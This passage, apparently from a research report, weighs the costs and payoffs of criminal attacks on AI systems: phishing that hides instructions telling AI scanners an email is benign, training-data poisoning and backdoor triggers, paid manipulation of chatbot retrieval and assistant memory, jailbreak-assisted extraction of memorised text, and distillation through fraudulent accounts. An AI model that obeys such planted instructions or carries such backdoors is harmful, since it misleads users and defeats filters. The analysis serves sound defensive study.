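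The largest campaign, which Microsoft (2026) found, sent phishing emails about business loans in which an invisible character split words such as "funding". AI security research had made this trick well known by using characters from the same obscure group to hide instructions for language models. The phishers used the character only to stop filters from recognising the words, as spammers had long done with other invisible characters.

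The campaign sent 2.37 million messages on its busiest day. On the first day of the new trick, it used 148 sender domains with names built from a small set of financial words. Microsoft says that checks unrelated to the invisible character, such as the sender's reputation, flagged more than 99 per cent of the messages. At that rate, fewer than 24,000 messages on the busiest day would have passed those checks. The phishers largely stopped using the trick in May, after about three months, but continued the campaign, which had begun without it.

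Some phishers now write emails to fool language models. Bertiger and Wescott, in *Prompt injection attacks don’t look like what you’re seeing in social media*, describe emails padded with an Adidas newsletter and a passage from a romance novel. They call this indirect prompt injection, but the padding contains no instructions, so it is closer to evasion. Explicit instructions to a model made up less than 1 per cent of the prompt injection they saw. Their employer, Sublime Security, sells an email filter that caught both messages. "We did not see it work," Wescott said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*.

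Some phishing emails do contain explicit instructions to AI models. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* covers a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025, with hidden text instructing any language model to classify the email as benign. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a more elaborate attempt. The phishers disguised a passage as technical data from a web browser and wrote part of it in the first person, as if the model were speaking. Sublime's filter detected these emails, which also contained a false deadline, misleading links and a stolen conversation.

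Attackers still seem to rely mostly on simple tricks in email and on the web. Almost all the evidence comes from companies that sell filters, and they can count only the messages they eventually detected.

### Fake faces at the bank

Criminals spend more when they attack the face checks that banks use to confirm a customer's identity. iProov (2026), a company that sells such checks, reports that a group in Hong Kong merged its members' faces with the photographs on 21 stolen identity cards. Roughly 30 of the group's 44 applications for bank accounts succeeded. Police arrested eight people in April 2025.

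The accounts are valuable for cashing out because an account in a stolen name can replace a money mule. AI can also make willing mules more useful. Việt Nam News' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering* describes a ring that paid people to open accounts, then used AI-generated videos of their faces to approve transfers of 10 million dong ($392) or more, so the account holders did not need to be present. Police estimate that the ring laundered more than $39 million between September 2024 and April 2025.

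Other cases show what the work involves. A man in the Netherlands opened 46 accounts at ABN AMRO with altered selfies, according to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Some of the identity documents he used came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat. The bank began investigating after one application combined a woman's document with a man's face. In Spain, a suspect allegedly tried 38 times to impersonate 30 people in live video checks, using face-changing software, forged documents and a special lighting rig. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that police also found more than 320 phone lines across 24 devices.

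These attacks count as evasion, but none of the reports mentions a calculation aimed at a particular model. The criminals use general software that produces a convincing face. Many then feed the video directly into the checking system through a virtual camera, a program that replaces the phone's real camera. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports that the identity company Entrust found a 165 per cent rise in deepfake detections in a year, though this could partly reflect better detection.

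Here too, an older method makes it unnecessary to attack the model. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Banking fraudster sentenced* describes two people in Britain who put their own photographs into passports with other people's details and then sent the banks real selfies. The face check had nothing to detect because both pictures showed the same person. One of them submitted 90 applications.

### The terms of the sum

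Phishing and face fraud fit the profit formula in different ways.

| Term | Phishing pages and emails | Face checks |
|---|---|---|
| N, targets | Up to millions of messages a day | Dozens of applications in most cases |
| q, chance of success | Very low per message | About two in three in Hong Kong |
| s × v, spendable value | Small on average, and stolen passwords are hard to turn into money | Higher, because the account can receive and move stolen money |
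| c, cost per target | Close to zero | A stolen identity and some work for each application |
| F, fixed cost | A kit and a few edits | Face-swapping software, virtual cameras, sometimes special equipment |
| L, cost of getting caught | Low for bulk senders who hide behind disposable domains | Substantial, although cases often become public because of an arrest |

A gradient-based tool has to earn phishers more than the tricks they already use. In the invented campaign described earlier, 100,000 messages went out, 1 in 1,000 succeeded and each victim was worth $200. If the tool adds $5,000 to the fixed cost, it must raise the success rate to at least 1.25 in 1,000 to pay for itself. If a security company recognises the tool's output after the first 10,000 messages and the phisher goes back to the old tricks, the success rate on those messages must reach 3.5 in 1,000. A company can block a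 blurred logo just as quickly, but the phisher then loses only a few minutes' work.

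## Poisoning training data and selling influence over AI answers

Most companies in the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues kept outsiders away from their training data, so poisoning their models looks harder than blurring a logo. But developers of large language and image models train on text and pictures from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers have shown that an attacker could get material into such data for tens of dollars, so cost alone can't explain why criminals don't poison it.

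### Ways into a training set

Developers often share image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and could infringe copyright. Users download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was compiled. In the meantime, some website owners let their domain names expire. Anyone who buys one of these domains can put any picture at the old address, and the dataset will pair it with the old caption.

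Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, priced this attack on ten datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 408 million images. To see whether people still downloaded the images, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and returned an error message for every image request. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

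The researchers tested the effect on their own computers by replacing 1,000 images in a copy of LAION-400M and training an image model on the result. The images they replaced came from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter label a chosen picture as indecent more than 90 per cent of the time.

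On Wikipedia, an attacker can exploit timing instead. Developers train on snapshots, complete copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia published twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot permanently keeps a malicious edit if the copying program reaches the article before they do. The program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach each one. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles, and between 1 and 25 per cent of those in other languages. They made no edits, and they conceded that bans and limits on editing would probably keep an attacker well below these figures.

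Both attacks have known remedies. The publishers of six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which show whether an image has changed since the dataset was compiled. But harmless changes such as resizing also alter the hash. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, so strict checking would discard most of the data. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested holding each snapshot for a day so that volunteers could correct it before publication.

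An attacker can also publish pages and wait for a developer's web crawler to collect them, which requires no purchases or careful timing. This is practical only if a small number of pages is enough to poison the model.

### How much poison a language model needs

In an early test, reported in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) planted false medical claims in a language model's training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false material made up 0.001 per cent of the data, and harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent. Scores on standard language tests didn't change, so a developer relying on them would have missed the attack. The review describes the process as cheap and technically simple. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's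 answers with a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9 per cent of the unsafe answers, and 81.3 per cent of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison, because even 0.001 per cent of hundreds of billions of words is millions of words.

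Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard amount of training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents |
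|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200.

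The pattern also held for other behaviours. An existing model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues also taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, this time during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

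These results make the attack look cheaper, but making a model produce gibberish does limited harm. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive realistic safety training. The language-switching backdoor weakened as the model trained on more clean text. They also leave open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more documents.

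### Turning a backdoor into money

A real attacker would have to publish more than 250 pages, since developers discard much of what they collect. If one page in a hundred made it into the training data, the attacker would need to publish 25,000. A language model can write that many cheaply, which keeps the fixed cost low, but making money from the result is harder.

First, the attacker has to wait much longer than with a phishing page, which can bring in passwords the same day. COYO-700M, one of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, took nearly a year to collect, and somebody then has to train a model on it and release it.

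During that time the attacker doesn't know whether the attack is working. The developer may never collect the pages, may filter them out, or may weaken the backdoor in later training. The attacker can try the trigger once the model is public, but if it fails, they won't know which step went wrong.

An attacker who types a working backdoor's trigger into a chatbot changes only their own conversation. That could be useful if the backdoor unlocks forbidden answers, but jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, can do the same without waiting for a model to be trained. To harm someone else, the attacker has to put the trigger into something that person's assistant will read. Anyone who can do this can already try indirect prompt injection, which needs no training run. A backdoor might make the injection more reliable, and this advantage would grow if developers got better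 at blocking ordinary injections.

The attacker could try to sell the trigger to someone with better access to victims. But a buyer would want proof that it works, and a full demonstration would reveal the trigger. The buyer would also have to trust that the seller hadn't sold it to others, and that the developer wouldn't replace the model soon.

An example with invented figures shows how these problems combine. Suppose the work costs $2,000. The pages have a 20 per cent chance of getting into a widely used model's training data, the backdoor has a 30 per cent chance of surviving later training, and the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting the trigger in front of a victim worth robbing. The plan then has a 0.6 per cent chance of success, so a successful attack would have to bring in about $333,000 for the attacker to break even on average. Even if the first two steps were certain,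 it would have to bring in $20,000, whereas the invented phishing campaign described earlier made a profit of $18,500.

Criminals buy expired domains for purposes other than poisoning training data. Carlini and colleagues cite cases in which buyers spread malware, took over email addresses linked to the domain, or showed advertisements. They also searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, which would suggest poisoning. They found one, bought by a domain name speculator who could have poisoned a dataset but instead answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. The search covered only image datasets and ended in 2022.

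### Spammers and the Gmail filter

Spammers have tried to poison a model when they could profit from it directly. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, reported that some of the most advanced spam groups had marked huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

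The spammers avoided most of the problems that a backdoor creates. Gmail's report button let every user add to the filter's training data, so the spammers didn't have to hope that a crawler would collect their pages. They chose when to send their own messages and could check in a test account whether they arrived. They didn't have to find a buyer for the attack, because every extra message that reached an inbox could bring in a sale. Their main cost was the accounts they used to send false reports.

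Bursztein described attempts but gave no figures for how much extra spam got through, so the case is better evidence of what motivates criminals than of how well poisoning works.

### Paying to appear in a chatbot's answer

Attackers can change a chatbot's answers without touching its training data. Many assistants use retrieval, which means they search the web when a user asks a question and base the answer on the pages they find. Chinese media call the abuse of retrieval "AI poisoning", but it isn't poisoning in the sense used here, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, compares it to giving the model a doctored reference library.

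Businesses already pay for influence over AI answers. The industry calls this generative engine optimisation (GEO), after the search engine optimisation that companies use to rise in Google's results. According to a forecast in Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), the GEO market will grow by 33 per cent a year to $7.3 billion in 2031, which would imply about $1.75 billion in 2026. The forecast includes honest work, such as publishing accurate product information where assistants will find it.

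The dishonest version became widely known in China on 15 March 2026, when the state broadcaster CCTV covered it in its annual consumer rights programme. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes how an industry insider invented a smartwatch for the reporters, the Apollo-9, whose features included "quantum entanglement sensing". The insider used GEO software bought on an ordinary shopping site to write and publish reviews by fictional customers and experts. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several were. According to Beijing Youth Daily, the watch appeared when users asked for health wristband recommendations without naming it.

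A three-month subscription to a GEO service costs between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765). CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's international service, reported that one provider told the programme it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could put a product in the top three on virtually any AI platform. A company that earned 100 yuan from each sale would recover the price of the cheapest subscription with 36 extra sales.

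Many customers are small or new brands that can't afford advertising on the big platforms. Wang Dingtao, an official of a digital culture industry association in Beijing, told Beijing Youth Daily that makers of health products, cosmetics and specialised appliances were especially interested, because their margins are high and standards in their industries are less developed. Providers first agree with the customer which chatbots and search terms to target. They then place articles on news sites that accept payment, which chatbots tend to give more weight to, and on cheaper personal accounts, which also accept material that the news sites reject. To prove delivery, they ask the chatbot the same questions before and after the campaign. They consider the basic job done if the brand was missing at first and now appears.

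A brand may appear in a chatbot's answer by chance, because the chatbot can answer the same question differently from one hour to the next. Chen and Zhu, competition law specialists at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that a single answer is not enough to establish an effect. They recommend repeated tests over time, together with records of what the provider published. Such tests also measure mentions rather than sales. Wang Sheng, who manages content licensing at the state news site People's Daily Online, told Beijing Youth Daily that AI systems may collect low-quality promotional articles and still treat them as noise.

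The Apollo-9 case is good evidence that the method can work, but it was a television demonstration without a comparison group, and China Media Project places it within a wider official campaign about the dangers of AI. Beijing Youth Daily reports a commercial case in which an obscure liquor brand used small websites to publish articles that ranked it above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands. Several AI platforms then listed the obscure brand among the country's ten best.

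Providers face some legal risk, but it looks small compared with their income. In October 2026 ITHome's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reported that Shenzhen's market regulator had fined a small provider 50,000 yuan (about $7,200) for mass-producing false rankings. The income from fourteen of the cheapest subscriptions would cover the fine. Chen and Zhu point out that a regulator can punish invented rankings as false advertising without proving that any chatbot repeated them, which makes such cases easier to bring.

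In late April, China's internet regulator began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, with this kind of manipulation as one of its main targets, according to China Daily. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) covers the country's new voluntary standards for GEO contracts, pricing and manipulation. But Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the trade was continuing and that the broadcast had made more people aware of it. Providers now preferred terms such as "source management".

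### Planting instructions in an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence assistants more directly. Many assistants can store facts and preferences between conversations, and most accept links that open a new conversation with a request already filled in. A company can use both features in a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking the button asks the assistant to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it may favour the company in later conversations about other things.

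Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that a search for such links in 60 days of email traffic found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. All were real businesses rather than scammers or hackers, and one sold security products. However, one prompt promoted a web domain easily confused with a well-known site, which a fraudster would also find useful.

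This attack costs almost nothing. Free software called CiteMET supplies the code for the buttons, and its promoters describe it as a way to grow a company's presence in AI memory. The company doesn't have to find victims, because its own visitors click the button.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how often an assistant saved the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the analysts could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. The number of companies is also small, though the analysts saw only links sent by email. A company can reasonably install the button without knowing whether it works, because even a tiny benefit exceeds the cost.

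### The Pravda network

Governments and their supporters may want to influence chatbots even when they have nothing to sell. Pravda is a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites copy their material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder cites traffic data that put one site below 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably aimed at chatbots and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

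A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as writing of "retrieved data", though news coverage often attributed the result to training data.

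Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited Pravda to support a false claim.

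| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had identified the claim as disinformation. Their own study was small, testing four chatbots on a single day and only in English. One of the four, Gemini, supported false claims in 13.5 per cent of its answers.

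The two explanations overlap, because somebody who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim will do best in a data void, a subject that nobody else has covered. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but note that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, which doesn't look like a search for gaps. Neither study shows that Pravda changed what a model had learned. A link to a Pravda page is evidence that the chatbot found the page by searching the web when somebody asked a question.

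The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed are a poor guide to how many Pravda would need. Their trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicted the poisoned documents, whereas a false story about the war in Ukraine competes with a vast amount of accurate reporting. Pravda's output in 2024 was more than 14,000 times those 250 documents, but none of the answers on widely debunked claims cited it.

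Whoever pays for the network may also find it hard to judge its results. Alyukov and colleagues note that the people who run Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Why sellers prefer retrieved pages

A company that pays for generative engine optimization (GEO) can check the results by asking a chatbot. This helps explain why paid services focus on retrieval even though planting documents in training data is cheap.

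| | Backdoor in training data | False reports to Gmail | Articles for chatbots to retrieve | Memory buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a result | Until somebody trains and releases a model | Until the filter learns from the reports | Hours to days in the CCTV demonstration | One click |
| How the payer can check | Try the trigger after release | Send mail to a test account | Ask the chatbot | Look in one's own assistant's memory |
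| Who pays | No known buyer | The spammer | Mostly small and new brands | The company that installs the button |
| Evidence of effect | Laboratory experiments | None published | A demonstration and a few commercial examples | Varies by assistant, not measured |

Speed also lets providers correct their mistakes. They keep testing different questions. If a chatbot ignores one set of articles, they can rewrite them or try another website, whereas somebody who seeds training data might get only one attempt per model.

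Targeting retrieval also suits a subscription business. Rivals publish their own articles and chatbot developers change which sources they trust, so a customer who wants to stay in the answers has to keep paying. According to Beijing Youth Daily, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, now ranks official sites and central media above local and trade media, and treats unlicensed personal accounts as high-risk sources. These rules raise the price of influence, because sellers have to place more articles on news sites and fewer on cheap accounts.

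Developers may eventually train new models on the same articles. Lian warns of a "synthetic consensus", in which models retrieve and learn from many AI-written pages that seem independent but repeat the same source. Deleting the original article may not help, because, as Chen and Zhu note, copies remain on other sites and in caches. GEO providers could therefore poison training data as a by-product, at no extra cost, since their customers have already paid for the articles.

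## Recovering private training data from a model

Developers train models on web text that includes personal details, such as email signatures and home addresses. Inversion is an attempt to extract those details from the trained model. In 2023 researchers did this to ChatGPT with $200 of queries, so the price of querying can't be what deters criminals.

### Making ChatGPT repeat a word

A fine-tuned chatbot rarely reproduces the web text it has memorised. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got ChatGPT to do so by asking it to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often began producing other text, most of it nonsense but some of it an exact copy of training data. Repeating "company" produced training data more than 164 times as often as repeating "know".

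With the $200, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 different memorised passages, including code, extracts from novels and the contact details of dozens of people. The longest was a website's terms of service. The researchers also searched 15,000 outputs for personal details, such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, and found memorised ones in 16.9 per cent, or about 2,500 outputs. That is far more than the dozens of people identified, but the categories included fax numbers and web addresses, which may belong to companies.

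Checking the results took more work than getting them. The researchers combined four public collections of web text into a 9-terabyte dataset and searched it for exact matches with the model's outputs. Building the index and running all the searches for the paper took three weeks on one very large computer. They also searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them online, while their own dataset contained 70.

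The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published it 90 days later. ChatGPT then began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' summary, points out that blocking one request leaves the memorised text in the model. The method did not work on any other company's product they tried, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

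### What later models reveal

Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples from commercial assistants with two new attacks, described in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. But the yield can be very low. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) cites a test on Gemini 1.5 Pro in which only 0.35 per cent of the text the model produced after it drifted was training data, and calls the attack "prohibitively expensive".

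An attacker who knows what to look for can get much more. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of well-known books and repeatedly asked them to continue. Two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, needed a jailbreak first. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of asking the model to continue |
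|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Most of their other attempts recovered no more than a tenth of a book, although they mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are only a rough guide to current products. Popular books are also easy to extract, because models memorise text best when it appears many times in the training data, whereas a private person's phone number may appear only once.

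Famous people's personal details are more like the text of the books. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2, a model anyone can download, about 28 public figures. It always gave a precise birthday, and it gave a consistent email address 58 per cent of the time and a consistent home address 54 per cent of the time, though a consistent answer can still be wrong.

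Attackers can recover much less about ordinary people. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in 32 languages. The models' training data is public, so the researchers could check every answer. When they asked for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone, less than 1 per cent of the answers were real. When they supplied the text that came just before an email address in the training data, the largest model completed the address correctly about 1 per cent of the time.

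Many of these successes were probably guesses. If the prompt contains a person's name, a model can generate a Gmail address in the usual firstname.lastname pattern, which will sometimes be correct even for people who were not in its training data. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier research overstated the risk. But their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and larger models memorise more, so commercial models may reveal more.

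Other tests have found higher rates. In *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), an older model called GPT-J correctly completed 16 per cent of email addresses and 4 per cent of phone numbers when given the preceding text. But an attacker who has that text probably also has the page with the address on it.

Chatbots also give out personal details that they find by searching the web, which is not inversion. In 2026 the journalist Matt Novak asked ChatGPT for his own phone number and address. Novak reports in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) that both answers were real but out of date, and apparently came from a records request he made in 2016. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused to give his number. A few months earlier, Grok had disclosed home addresses and phone numbers of people who were not public figures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive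 Personal Data of Individuals* (2025). These disclosures may help a stalker whether the details come from the model's memory or from a search.

### Membership inference and model inversion

Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, yields less than recovering text because the attacker must already have the record. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original method, in which the attacker trains several imitations of the target model, some with the record and some without it, and then checks which group the target resembles.

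This works poorly on large language models because they are usually trained on each document only a few times, among billions of others. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that text inside and outside the training data is often very similar.

Researchers score an attack by the chance that it ranks a random record from the training data above a random record from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on text containing email addresses, and average scores were between 0.5 and 0.6. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known methods, which requires training many comparison models. Even this method scored below 0.7 in practical settings, on models with at most a billion parameters.

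An attack that scores 0.7 is of little use to a blackmailer. Suppose someone tests 10,000 people against a clinic's model, and 100 of them were patients whose records the clinic used to train it. An attack with roughly this score might flag half the patients and a quarter of everyone else. It would then flag 50 patients and 2,475 other people, so only about 2 per cent of those flagged would be patients.

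In classic model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct a model's training data. With a face-recognition model, the attacker might search for the image that the model most strongly associates with a particular name. Grosse and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker trains a second model on the target model's outputs to regenerate the target's training data. The result is usually an approximation, whereas extraction from a language model can produce the exact text. Attackers have little reason to use the classic method on a chatbot, because they can just prompt it to produce text.

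### What stolen records cost

Criminals can buy personal data instead of extracting it from a model. Malware called an infostealer copies saved logins from an infected computer into a file called a log. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) found some of these logs on hacking forums and access to the same victims for sale on a site called Genesis Market. The site also supplied a special browser for opening the victims' accounts.

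Identity records were cheap as well. SSNDOB Marketplace, which US authorities seized in 2022, had listed names, birth dates and Social Security numbers for about 24 million people, according to the IRS's *SSNDOB Marketplace, a series of websites* (2022). Gizmodo's *Massive Internet Identity Theft Marketplace Shut Down by Feds* puts the site's revenue at more than $19 million, or about 79 cents per person listed. The actual price per record may have been quite different, because some records probably never sold and others may have sold several times.

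| Source | Cost per person or account | What the criminal gets |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Market | Median $5; 91% cost $1–20 | Access to an infected victim's online accounts |
| Database Market, a similar site | Median $7; 91% cost $1–30 | Access to an online account |
| SSNDOB | About $0.79 in revenue per person listed | Name, birth date and Social Security number |
| ChatGPT in 2023 | About $3.30 in queries, if "dozens" means 60 people | Scattered contact details |

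One SSNDOB customer used such records to steal and launder nearly $10 million, according to a US Attorney's statement carried by InsuranceNewsNet. These prices are a few years old, and police have continued to close markets. In 2025 US authorities seized cryptocurrency and 145 web domains from BidenCash, an alleged market for stolen credit cards (McGrath, 2025, *The Department of Justice just seized crypto and 145 web domains*).

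### The cost of a usable record

A thief can use a recovered record only if it is real, current and complete enough for fraud. To combine the ChatGPT results with some invented figures, suppose the 15,000 outputs cost the full $200 and contained the details of 60 people. If half of these records are still current, and a fifth of the current ones are complete enough for fraud, six are usable, at a cost of about $33 each in queries.

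The thief also has to separate the real details from the invented ones. In the study, 85.8 per cent of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details actually did, so about 2,950 outputs would need checking. Checking them at a minute each and $15 an hour would add roughly $740 and raise the cost to about $157 per usable record.

Software could do much of this work, but even if checking were free, $33 is more than six times the median price on Genesis Market. Stolen logins also go out of date. If only one in five still worked, each working login would cost $25, and the thief could test it by logging in. The estimate depends heavily on the invented shares. If all 60 records were usable and checking were free, each would cost slightly less than one victim's data on Genesis, but it would provide contact details rather than access to an account.

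It is difficult to check whether extracted data is real because language models produce convincing inventions. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J produced 374 real addresses from Enron emails after 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header. But a model asked to complete "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists. Real details can also belong to the wrong person. When Novak asked for another phone number, ChatGPT gave him one for a different Matt Novak. Even researchers can mistake text copied from the prompt for recited training data, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows.

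A thief who confirms a phone number by finding it online didn't need the model, because the number was already public. People-search websites sell the same information legally. When EPIC, an American privacy group, asked Gemini where to find somebody's home address, the chatbot listed several such sites, including one that shows current and past addresses for free. AI is also making it cheaper to gather public information. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines how language-model agents can assemble profiles of people from their public traces.

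A leaked database is also better for fraud in other ways. Its records may be only days old, whereas a model contains nothing newer than its training data. A database keeps each person's name, birth date and account number together, so the thief doesn't have to work out which details belong to whom. It also lets the thief choose victims, such as customers of a bank with weak checks. The repeated-word attack didn't let the attacker choose whose details the model produced. An attacker can ask a model about a named person instead, but this seems to work best for celebrities.

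### When recovered data could be worth more

Inversion would be more attractive if a model had learned secrets that the attacker couldn't find elsewhere. A hospital or law firm might fine-tune a model on its own files and then let outsiders query it. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) studies this risk. Luo and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so their low rates may not apply. The attacker couldn't confirm such secrets with a web search, but could test some directly, for instance by trying a password. An attacker who can break into the organisation would still do better to copy the files.

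A blackmailer needs only one damaging record, so a low yield matters less. But they must know that the record is true, or at least persuade the victim that other people would believe it. A spy may also want a single fact, and an intelligence agency can often check it against other sources. The agency doesn't have to sell what it finds, so the cash-out problem in the profit formula doesn't apply.

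There seems to be no public case of a criminal or spy profiting from training data recovered in this way. There are none among the real attacks that Raff and colleagues collected, or among the five attacks on machine learning that practitioners described in the 2022 survey. Inversion is hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that it is rare than it would be for theft of money.

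Copyright holders do have a use for extraction, because the output is evidence in court, so they don't need a buyer. They already own the text, so they can supply the opening words and check the output immediately. In a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, a court found that OpenAI could infringe copyright both by storing memorised works in a model and by reproducing them. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it in January 2026. In two American cases, judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. Damages can be substantial, so a plaintiff could reasonably spend $120 to recover most of a novel.

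## Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

Companies that develop AI models can also use what they extract without finding a buyer for it. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from its model, Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic had accused several more companies, and it attributed 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba alone.

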